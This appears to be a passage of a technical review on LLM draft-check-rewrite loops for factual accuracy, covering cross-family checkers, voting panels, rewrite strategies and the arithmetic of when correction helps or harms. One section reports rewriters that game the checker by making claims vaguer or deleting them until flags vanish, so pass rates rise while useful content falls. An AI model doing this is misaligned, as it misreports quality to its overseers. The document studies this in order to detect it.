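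In a follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same material to models from other developers. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, whether or not its mistakes differed from Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

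A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other models to gaps or biases in their training. Of those 187, 136 were claims that a feature or tool in the text didn't exist. A builder can reduce this risk by telling the checker to judge claims only by the source facts.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for using a different model as the checker. The study covered 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating answers until the checker approved one. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The more the checker's own answers resembled the writer's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

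These models also had no source facts to work from. A checker that has the relevant passage needs less knowledge of its own, so a smaller model may be enough. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, a 13-billion-parameter checker gave better results than the 70-billion-parameter version from the same family. A sensible first choice is a model from another family that performs well on labelled examples from the task.

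### Several models voting

Voting works best when the models make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the same choice that many checkers make. Kohli compared the labels with the majority view of 100 people.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

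A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

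People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the errors are debatable. But the problem remained on the 179 clearest pairs, where the nine models were worth 2.67 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten models, which was worth 3.51 votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Voting can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every member. Using a panel also helps builders without labelled examples avoid relying on a poor checker. For checking claims against documents, the benefit currently looks small, because Hobbs and Hinson's three-model system is effectively tied with the best single model.

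A builder also has to decide what happens when the models disagree, even with a two-model jury such as the one in Xie and Ni's news system. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones, and the loop acts if either checker flags a claim. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 4% of the wrong claims. With the correlation from Kohli's panel, both would miss about 10%, and at least one would flag about 15% of the correct claims. The loop would catch more errors than it would with a single checker, but it would also rewrite more correct text.

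### Deterministic tests

A deterministic test uses fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. The system in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) compares each generated table cell with the source document, using text matching that tolerates small differences. It shows an expert how close the match is, and the expert decides.

In the footbridge example, a program that searched the note for "48" would find no match, even if a language model misread the note. It would also find no match for "two years later", although the note's dates support that claim, and it would approve a wrong length if the same number appeared elsewhere in the note. Like the number rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system, such tests are more useful for choosing which claims to check more closely than for deciding whether they are correct.

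### New evidence or another look

Asking a model to reconsider may do nothing if the model receives no new information. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested this with two models that could look up missing evidence. Each task showed a small table of candidates, with one relevant field marked as not supplied, and asked whether exactly one candidate qualified. The instructions defined "not supplied" as unknown, not false, and let the model call a tool once to reveal the value.

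In one example, Lucas met all three conditions. Emma met two, and her value for the third was missing. Qwen3-32B wrote that Emma might also qualify, but then excluded her because it could not confirm the missing value. It named Lucas as the established answer without using the tool.

Qwen3-32B made unsupported final claims like this in 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%). Gemma 4 made none in 512 because it used the tool every time, so Bronder had no Gemma errors to test correction on.

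For Qwen3-32B, Bronder returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 claims had occurred and continued the conversation in three ways. The tool's responses differed by only one character, a code whose meaning varied between tasks:

| Information in the tool's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | The model withdrew 33 of 33 claims. |
| No information | The model changed 0 of 33 claims. |
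| Evidence for the claim | The model kept 33 of 33 claims, so the evidence harmed none. |

The extra turn alone had no effect. The evidence corrected the claims even though the same model was continuing the same conversation.

Bronder also tested an automatic rule on 64 other cases with a missing value. Whenever the model gave a definite answer without the evidence it needed, a program requested that evidence and had the model answer again. The rule applied in 21 cases: ten where the original answer was wrong and 11 where it was right by luck. The model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the other 11, so correct answers rose from 54 to 64. Answers with adequate evidence rose from 43 to 64.

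In another 32 cases, the table was already complete, and the model's answers stayed correct in all of them, including 30 in which it received evidence it didn't need.

The tasks were small and artificial, and Bronder tested only whether the model would withdraw a positive claim. The program could also identify missing evidence exactly by trying every permitted value and seeing whether the answer changed, which is rarely possible with ordinary text. A loop could follow a similar rule by searching the source again when a claim has no supporting passage and giving the checker any new passage it finds.

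### Can a model correct itself?

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Song recounts that attempts at correction could make the answers worse. That result is dated because it concerned much older models, but newer studies still disagree about how much self-correction helps.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction with and without outside resources, though the results were steadier with them. Lu and colleagues found little benefit from self-checking in the stronger model families they tested. They suggest that these models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old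 Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because stronger models' remaining errors are harder to fix.

The results also vary between strong models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was more reliable than Gemini 2.5 Pro at criticising its own answers. However, both models had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's work. Some mistakes are therefore hard for any checker to find, even one that did not make them.

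When a loop checks facts, it matters whether the checker works from memory or from a source. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. A model that has learned the wrong date for an event can't correct it from memory. Checking from memory may work better when the model has learned the right answer but failed to use it, as in Dhuliawala and colleagues' example of Hillary Clinton's birthplace.

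When the checker has a source, it can compare the claim with a passage. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that the writer's own model can be a useful checker if it focuses on particular claims and looks up evidence that the writer missed. Bronder's results support the part about looking up evidence. The 2023 finding is therefore a reason to give the checker source facts, but it does not rule out using the writer's own model. That model can still misread the source the same way twice, so a capable checker from another model family is safer.

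## Rewriting what was flagged: delete, replace or rephrase

The rewriter can delete a flagged claim, replace it with text copied from the source, or rephrase it. The choice was easy in the footbridge example because the note included the correct length and didn't mention a petition. It is harder when a claim mixes true and false details.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried deleting, replacing and rephrasing the same claims. One draft read, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source confirmed the prison term but not the arrest date.

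| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | (nothing) |
| Replace | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rephrase | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deletion lost the true prison term along with the unsupported date, while the other two actions kept it.

Copied text has a different weakness in that it may not fit. Another draft described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. The program replaced this with the source text that overlapped most with the claim: "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence agrees with the source but describes the menu, so the reader learns nothing about the ambiance.

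Rephrasing can fix one detail without changing the rest of a sentence. In a set of computer instructions, it changed "Default browser section" to the correct "Web browser section". But the model writes new text when it rephrases, so it can also introduce a new mistake.

### A comparison on 916 answers

Mulakkayala and colleagues used RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents, including summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. Human annotators had marked the unsupported passages.

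A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers as faulty. Annotators had marked errors in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with marked errors, so those were never repaired.

The repair had four steps:

1. A program with fixed rules split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims.
2. The model Qwen-2.5-32B compared each claim with the source and estimated the probability that the source supported it. It flagged the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5.
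3. The program produced three repaired versions of each answer. The first deleted every flagged claim. The second looked for source text to put in its place and deleted the claim if nothing suitable turned up. The third tried rephrasing, then source text, then deletion.
4. Three models judged the original and repaired answers. An answer counted as faulty if the judge marked even one unsupported passage.

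| | Original | Delete | Replace | Rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged faulty by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion removed the most errors, followed by replacing and then rephrasing. The methods that removed more errors also kept less text. The difference between replacing and rephrasing was small, and it could be due to chance when Llama was the judge.

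All three versions relied heavily on deletion. In the rephrasing version, the program accepted a rewrite for only 913 of the 3,014 flagged claims. It used source text for 459 and deleted the other 1,642. The replacement version deleted 2,248. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of deletion and can't show how well rephrasing would work without deletion as a fallback.

### Why the judges disagree on the level

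With Qwen as the judge, deletion cut the share of answers judged faulty by 39 percentage points, compared with only 4 points with Gemma as the judge. The judges differ greatly in strictness. Of the 176 answers in which the annotators found no errors, Qwen judged 25.6% clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

The scoring makes this difference larger because one marked passage makes an answer faulty. A repair that removes three errors out of four therefore leaves the score unchanged. A judge as strict as Gemma nearly always still marks something, so its scores improve little even when the repair has removed many errors.

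The order doesn't depend on strictness in the same way. Shorter answers give every judge fewer passages to flag, which probably explains much of the agreement. The large effect measured by Qwen needs extra caution because Qwen also chose which claims to repair, so it was partly grading its own decisions.

An empty answer would get a perfect score from all three judges. The amount of text kept is a useful second figure, but it doesn't measure quality either. The sentence about the menu counts as kept text even though it destroyed the original meaning, and so would a harmful rewrite of the same length. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, so their results can't show which version readers would prefer.

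### Repairs to answers that were already correct

The pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators had marked as clean. It deleted an average of 2.7 claims per edited answer.

To find out why, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the checker's flags with the human annotations for 6,921 claims whose position in the text they could match. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, and annotators had marked errors in 1,035 of those, a precision of 0.401. It missed 171 of the 1,206 claims with marked errors, a recall of 0.858.

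The checker caught most errors, but three of every five flags were false alarms. It flagged about 27% of the claims annotators left unmarked. The average answer contained almost nine claims, so few answers could avoid being flagged.

A stricter cut-off for flagging would have helped a little. If the checker had flagged only claims with a support probability below 0.10, false alarms would have fallen from 1,549 to 1,098, but missed errors would have risen from 171 to 254. The best cut-off also depends on the task. The 0.5 cut-off flagged about half of the claims in replies to questions but a third of those in summaries.

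Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared RAGTruth's original annotations with a refined set. In 676 cases, the refined set marked errors in an answer that the original annotators had left unmarked. In one, the source reported that 95 passengers and 5 crew had fallen ill, 100 people in total, but the answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. The checker's true precision may therefore be higher than 0.401, and some edits to "clean" answers may have been improvements.

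### Safeguards on edits

The simplest safeguard is to let the rewriter change only the flagged words, because a model that reproduces the whole draft can alter any part of it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second task undid the first, so a perfect editor would restore the original document. After 20 edits, even the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. These tasks were much larger than correcting a date, and newer models may do better, but the results show why a loop should not regenerate correct text on every pass.

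A program can copy the unchanged text instead. *ZINA* (2025), a correction system for models that handle images as well as text, uses a fixed function for this, so the model works only on the faulty words. In *CLFEC*, a study of proofreading in Chinese by Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a model submitted the exact words to be changed. If those words did not appear in the text or appeared more than once, a program rejected the edit and returned an explanation so the model could try again.

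The rewriter also needs to know which detail failed. In *FactSelfCheck* (2025), a model corrected its own answers after receiving a list of errors. The share of factual sentences rose from 23% to 31% when the list identified the wrong facts, and to 25% when it identified only the sentences containing them.

As another safeguard, Mulakkayala and colleagues' program rejected any edit with a number, date or name absent from the source, and then had the checker score the edited claim again. Together, these tests rejected 773 of the 1,686 rewrites the model proposed.

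Tests for names and numbers need to allow for differences in format. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a system in which a program calculates the best credit cards for a customer and a language model explains the choice. The model lists the names and numbers behind each claim, and the system looks them up in lists of permitted values. The system rejected 2400.0 because the permitted value was 2400.00. Converting all numbers to a standard form first would avoid this. The system also checks only the values that the model lists, so it misses a wrong number that appears in the explanation but not in the list.

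The sentence about the restaurant's menu came straight from the source, so neither a more tolerant test nor a second check of the claim would have stopped it. To catch it, the checker would also have to check whether the new claim is about the same thing as the old one.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole text and keeps a revision only if it raises factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports. But deleting an unsupported claim can raise this score as much as correcting it. In the footbridge draft, correcting the length and cutting the petition gives six supported claims out of six. Cutting both claims gives five out of five. Both revisions score 100%, although only the first includes the bridge's length.

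### Satisfying the checker without fixing the error

A rewriter can also get a claim through the checker by making it vaguer. It could change "The steel bridge is 48 metres long" to "The steel bridge is less than 100 metres long." The note supports this, so the flag disappears, but the reader still doesn't learn the length. After a few more such changes, a draft could pass every check and contain almost nothing useful. In Masimov and colleagues' cardiology system, the rewriter weakened some medically defensible claims until the checker stopped flagging them.

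Gupta's results show how a pass rate can hide lost content. The system sent failed claims back to the model once, with the reason for each failure:

| Model | Claims that passed, before and after | Verified claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

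The pass rate rose for all three models, though Llama's gain could be due to chance. But Llama and Sonnet gave the customer fewer verified claims after the repair than before. Most of the remaining failures were claims that cited the wrong kind of evidence, so these figures don't measure how many statements were false. They do support Gupta's recommendation to report the pass rate together with the number of verified claims.

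The same problem arises when developers train models to be factual. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. Some of the facts it added were less relevant to the question. With an additional reward for relevance, it won 54.4% of comparisons and precision still rose by 23.1 points. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a model could earn one factuality reward with true but off-topic claims. A correction loop doesn't train the rewriter, but if it accepts any revision with a better factuality score, it can also reward such claims.

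A builder can discourage unnecessary deletion or weakening of claims by giving the rewriter an order of preference. The rewriter should correct a claim if the source supplies the right information, make it less specific if the source supports only part of it, and delete it only if neither is possible. The loop should also record each action, so that a person can see how often it deleted or weakened claims instead of correcting them.

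### How much good content revision loses

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people examine corrections to 30 answers. Their system fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the system lost roughly four correct claims for every five errors it fixed.

Correction can make a good draft worse, because the draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct text to damage. When FactCorrector was given 100 short claims that were already true, a model acting as judge found that the text kept its meaning in 87, 78 or 60 cases, depending on which model ran the system. In another test, the original answers had a factual precision of about 89% or more. Most of the competing correction methods made these answers less accurate on average, while FactCorrector left them about the same or slightly better.

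Models also make changes unrelated to facts. Kai and colleagues found that models edited error-free text even when the instructions limited them to real errors, often explaining that the new wording was "more formal". Correcting language and facts in separate passes made this worse. Kimi-K2.5 made 0.68 edits per 100 characters of error-free text with separate passes, compared with 0.30 when it corrected both together.

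Correcting a summary can remove important points as well as accurate wording. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that revise summaries only for agreement with the source. Both improved agreement by about three points, but coverage of key facts fell from 46.4 by 2.6 points with one method and 3.6 with the other. The paper's own method, which also told the rewriter which key facts were missing and which sentences were wordy, improved agreement by 4.7 points and coverage by 13.6. These experiments used a small model from 2024, but they suggest that some of the loss comes from giving the rewriter only a list of errors. A loop could reduce that loss by also listing the points the draft has to keep.

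### Less detail as an alternative to deletion

When the source supports only part of a claim, a system can remove the unsupported detail and keep the rest. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agreement signed in Geneva. The evidence confirms the place but not the year, so the paper's system drops only the year.

The test covered 11,705 claims, of which about 900 were unsupported. Deleting doubtful claims removed 882 claims and left about 130 unsupported ones. Making some claims less specific removed 620 and left about 150 unsupported. The second method kept 262 more claims, some of them in a vaguer form, but left about 17 more errors. It also scored higher on Huang and colleagues' combined measure (0.913 against 0.902), but that measure gives a vague claim 60% of the credit of a precise one. A user who needs exact dates might give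 it much less.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the lost detail directly. They ask how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of entities that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of entities of that type})}.$$

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. A claim that fits everyone scores zero, so a rewriter can't score well by making empty statements. The measure is less suitable for claims that don't describe a countable group, such as an explanation of how a drug works.

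Goren and colleagues compared deleting doubtful claims with making them less specific, at equal amounts of retained information. Averaged across those amounts, making claims less specific gave error rates about 21% lower than deletion on biographies and 13% lower on questions about a range of subjects. Their system relied on the model's confidence in its own claims and did not consult a source. Source facts provide a better basis for choosing which detail to remove.

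### When the loss is worth accepting

A wrong detail can do far more damage than a missing one. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the error drew attention. Goren and colleagues point out that the claim would have been true without the words "very first". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares.

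A simple calculation shows when deletion makes sense. Let *p* be the checker's precision, *C* the cost of leaving a wrong claim in the text, and *V* the value of a correct one. If the only choice is to delete a flagged claim or leave it, deletion is better on average when

$$pC > (1-p)V, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{C}{V} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Deleting flagged claims at the RAGTruth experiment's precision of 0.401 is worthwhile if a wrong claim does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong drug dose or legal deadline easily meets that condition. If precision falls to 0.2, as it can when a draft has few errors left, a wrong claim has to do more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

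The calculation treats each claim separately, which can make deletion look safer than it is. Suppose a medical answer recommends a drug and then warns that patients with kidney disease should not take it. If the checker wrongly flags the warning and the rewriter deletes it, the remaining recommendation is dangerous for those patients. When a flagged claim is a warning, exception or condition, the loop should either send it to a person or also delete the statement it qualifies.

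## Why a loop stops too early or never stops

A rewriter that fixes wrong claims can also break correct ones, so another pass doesn't always improve a draft. Whether it does depends on how often each happens and how many claims were wrong to begin with. The checker can also end the loop too early by missing errors, or keep it running on a correct text by raising false alarms.

### The repair-and-spoil model

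Let *w* be the share of the draft's claims that are wrong. Suppose each pass repairs a wrong claim with probability *r* and spoils a correct one with probability *h*. After one pass, the wrong share is

$$w' = w(1-r) + (1-w)h,$$

where *w*(1 − *r*) is the share of old errors that survive and (1 − *w*)*h* is the share of new ones. The figures below are illustrative arithmetic for a draft that starts with 10% of its claims wrong, with *r* = 0.5:

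| | Wrong claims if *h* = 0.01 | Wrong claims if *h* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 10% | 10% |
| After one pass | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| After two passes | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| After three passes | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| Limit | 2.0% | 9.1% |

With *h* = 0.05, the loop barely reduces the number of wrong claims. In a draft of 100 claims, the first pass corrects five of the ten wrong ones but introduces errors into an average of 4.5 of the 90 correct ones.

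The limit is the point at which repairs and new errors balance, so that *wr* = (1 − *w*)*h*. Solving for *w* gives

$$w^* = \frac{h}{r+h}.$$

This formula does not include the starting share of wrong claims, so a good draft and a bad one approach the same share if the loop runs long enough, and the good one may get worse. With *h* = 0.05, a draft that starts with 5% of its claims wrong has 7.3% wrong after one pass. Each pass multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − *r* − *h*, or 0.49 when *h* = 0.01, so most of the gain comes in the first few passes.

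Both rates depend on the checker and the rewriter. If the checker catches 80% of wrong claims and the rewriter fixes five in eight of those, *r* is 0.5. If the checker flags 5% of correct claims and the rewriter makes one in five of those wrong, *h* is 0.01. With the same rewriter, a checker that flags 25% of correct claims would raise *h* to 0.05. A 25% false-alarm rate is realistic, since Mulakkayala and colleagues' checker had a slightly higher one. The calculation leaves out deletion, which removes a claim instead of making it right or wrong.

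### When another pass does more harm than good

A pass improves the draft only if it repairs more claims than it spoils. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes this condition in terms of the share of answers that are already correct, *p*:

$$r > \frac{p}{1-p}\,h.$$

When 75% are correct, the repair rate must be more than three times the spoil rate for a pass to improve the result. When 95% are correct, it must be more than 19 times the spoil rate, so a spoil rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) makes improvement impossible even if the rewriter fixes every error. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

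The change in accuracy after a pass shows only the difference between the number of errors fixed and the number introduced. Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading worked solutions by another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 correct ones to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

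Many published results don't give separate counts of the answers fixed and the answers spoiled. In the 2023 study by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 mathematics problems at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich points out that it could have spoiled eight answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine that were wrong. A builder would improve the rewriter differently in each case. A loop's log should therefore record whether each claim was correct before and after each pass, at least for a labelled sample.

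### Yang and colleagues' formula

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for models that answer a question several times. They express it as accuracy after *t* rounds:

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0).$$

Acc₀ is the starting accuracy and Upp is the limit. In the notation above, Upp is *r*/(*r* + *h*) and α is 1 − *r* − *h*. With *r* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01, accuracy tends to 98.0%, which matches the 2.0% of wrong claims in the table.

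Yang and colleagues tested the formula over five rounds with eight models and eight datasets, though they didn't test every model on every dataset. They estimated the two rates from a single round of correction and used them to predict the whole accuracy curve, which closely matched the measurements. When they started Llama3-8B-Instruct at accuracies from 0% to 100%, it ended at the same accuracy each time.

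Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made the same model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fall with further rounds. The question led the model to abandon more correct answers, which pushed the formula's limit below the starting accuracy. Preventing the model from changing any correct answer set *h* to zero, and accuracy then rose towards 100%.

These tests covered only correction without outside feedback. The models saw the question again and gave a new answer, with no source to consult and no checker that could end the process. The formula may still describe a loop of drafting, checking and rewriting, but the tests don't show that it does.

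The formula also requires *r* and *h* to stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues show that both were nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but there are several reasons to doubt that this holds for loops in general.

### Why the rates can change

Some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a draft has ten wrong claims, and the loop always repairs five of them while the checker always misses the other five. The first pass repairs half of the errors, so *r* appears to be 0.5. At a constant rate, 2.5 errors would remain after two passes and 1.25 after three, but this loop still has five. Yang and colleagues' equation for a single question avoids this problem because each question has its own rates, but applying one average rate to the whole dataset reintroduces it.

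The spoil rate can also rise. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measured how well models judged their own answers over repeated rounds of correction. As the rounds went on, the models flagged more of their wrong answers but left a much smaller share of their correct answers alone. Those correct answers stayed in the loop, where later rounds could break them. The share of correct answers that the models broke was larger than the share of wrong answers that they fixed.

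The form of the answer may matter too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared free text with multiple choice. In free text, models fixed errors quickly at first, but the meaning drifted over repeated revisions, and they changed more correct answers to wrong ones. In multiple choice, they rarely overturned a wrong first answer. In both formats, accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. Four of Yang and colleagues' eight datasets have fixed answer options, where stable rates are more likely than in a draft that a model keeps rewriting.

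A small change to the rewriter's input can alter its rates, including how often it breaks correct work. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. Adding material from a second model to the prompt raised that number to 100. A builder who changes the prompt, the source or the type of draft should measure the rates again.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, add the checker's own errors to the calculation. If a share *Q* of drafts is correct, the share that the checker approves is

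$$A = \rho_0(1-Q) + (1-\rho_1)Q,$$

where ρ₀ is the chance that it approves a wrong draft and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a correct one. They warn that *A* can rise while *Q* falls. This can't happen if the checker's error rates stay fixed and it approves correct drafts more often than wrong ones, because *A* and *Q* then move together. It can happen if the rewritten errors are harder to spot.

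Suppose the share of correct drafts falls from 80% to 75%, and the checker approves 80% of correct drafts throughout. If it approves 20% of wrong drafts at first and 50% later, its overall approval rate rises from 68% to 72.5%, so the loop appears to be improving even though fewer drafts are correct.

Wu and colleagues also criticise Yang and colleagues' formula because it can't describe accuracy that peaks and then falls. With constant rates, their own equation for a loop that repairs on every round can't produce a peak either, so a peak requires something else, such as changing rates. In one of their tests, the chance of damaging a correct solution was close to 94%. On a mathematics test designed to be difficult for such loops, stopping when the expected damage exceeded the expected repairs gave a final accuracy 60.6 percentage points higher than always making five repairs.

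### TIGER's bound

Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for TIGER, which scores each claim's risk against a list of facts taken from the input. If *R*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the total risk of all claims after *t* rounds, then after *T* rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[R^{(T)}] \le (1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta+\xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}.$$

The symbols have different meanings from those in Yang and colleagues' formula:

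- α is the share of claims that the system selects for repair in each round, starting with the riskiest.
- ε is the minimum proportion by which a repair lowers a selected claim's risk, on average.
- β is the most risk, on average, that a round of repairs adds to the other claims.
- ξ is the most risk, on average, that errors in extracting the claims add in each round.

The proof bounds the change in risk over one round, then applies that bound repeatedly to get the formula. The selected claims are the riskiest, so they carry at least a share α of the total risk. Repairing them removes at least a share αε of the total on average, while side effects and extraction errors add at most β + ξ. More rounds can't bring the guaranteed risk level below the fraction at the end of the formula. Like *h*/(*r* + *h*), this fraction grows with the damage done in each round and shrinks as repairs become more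 effective.

On captions, TIGER selects 20% of the claims in each round. Suppose, for illustration, that each repair halves a claim's risk, that β + ξ is 0.05, and that the total risk starts at 4. Then αε is 0.1 and the floor is 0.5. After five rounds the bound is about 2.9, still far above the floor, because TIGER repairs only a few claims in each round.

Zhao and colleagues assume that these limits exist and that the number of claims stays bounded. Their proof doesn't establish how large the limits are for a particular model. It also concerns the system's own risk score. If the model lists a fact from the input incorrectly, a wrong claim can match the list and receive a low score. The score is a total over all claims, so deleting correct ones can also lower it.

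In their measurements, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 7.0% without repair to 5.5% after three rounds and 5.0% after five. This flattening is consistent with a floor, but it doesn't test the bound, because other causes, such as errors the system never selects, would produce the same curve.

### Why a correct text can keep failing

A loop that requires a completely clean check becomes harder to satisfy as the text gets longer. If the checker flags each correct claim with probability *f*, and its false alarms are independent, a correct text of *n* claims passes with probability

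$$P(\text{clean check}) = (1-f)^n.$$

| False alarms per correct claim | Correct text of 20 claims passes | Correct text of 100 claims passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

If the checker had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim, independently on every pass, and the rewriter never introduced errors, a correct text of 20 claims would need an average of 2.8 checks to pass with no flags. A correct text of 100 claims would need about 169.

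In practice, false alarms are not independent. Mulakkayala and colleagues' checker had a false-alarm rate of about 27%, and their average answer had almost nine claims, so the formula predicts that about 6% of correct answers would go unedited. In fact, 16.5% did. False alarms may have clustered in particular answers, or the correct answers may have been shorter or easier to check.

If the checker misreads a correct sentence and flags it as an error, it will also probably flag it again on the next pass. The loop then can't finish until the rewriter changes or deletes something that was right. This is one reason to be suspicious of a clean check after many passes.

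Conflicting sources can keep a loop from ever stopping. Suppose the note on the Harnell footbridge gives its length as 84 metres, while a council brochure says 86. A checker that flags any disagreement with either source will reject both figures. If the rewriter changes 84 to 86 on one pass, it may change the figure back on the next.

Two wordings can alternate in the same way. Suppose nearly 200 people came to the opening, according to the note. The checker might reject "about 200" because it could mean more than 200, then reject "fewer than 200" as too vague, and the rewriter might go back to "about 200".

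A program can detect such cycles by comparing each new draft with every earlier one. If the models always give the same output for the same input, a repeated draft will lead to the same changes again, and the loop will never finish by itself. With less predictable models, the program can look for a claim that returns to an earlier wording. In either case, it should stop rewriting the claim that keeps changing and show a person the relevant sources.

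Another remedy is to review the faults a checker reports before rewriting the draft. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs in which a model does this review. The system accepts a proof only after five checks find no faults, to reduce the risk of missing an error.

Repeated checks need this kind of protection against false alarms. Checking a correct 20-claim text five times takes 100 separate verdicts. If 5% of verdicts on correct claims are false alarms, the text would pass all five checks only 0.6% of the time. The paper reports from experience that the checker seldom misses a critical error, but it doesn't measure how often the checker is wrong.

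### Stopping while errors remain

The repair-and-spoil model describes what happens if the passes continue, but a real loop stops at the first check that finds no errors, even if the checker missed one. If a draft contains one error, and the checker catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, the loop has a 20% chance of stopping after the first check with the error still in the draft.

If the checker catches an error but the rewriter fails to fix it, the checker may miss it on the next pass. If each check independently has a 20% chance of missing the error, the chance of at least one miss in five checks is 67%. The loop therefore often ends with a persistent error still in the draft because the checker eventually approves it.

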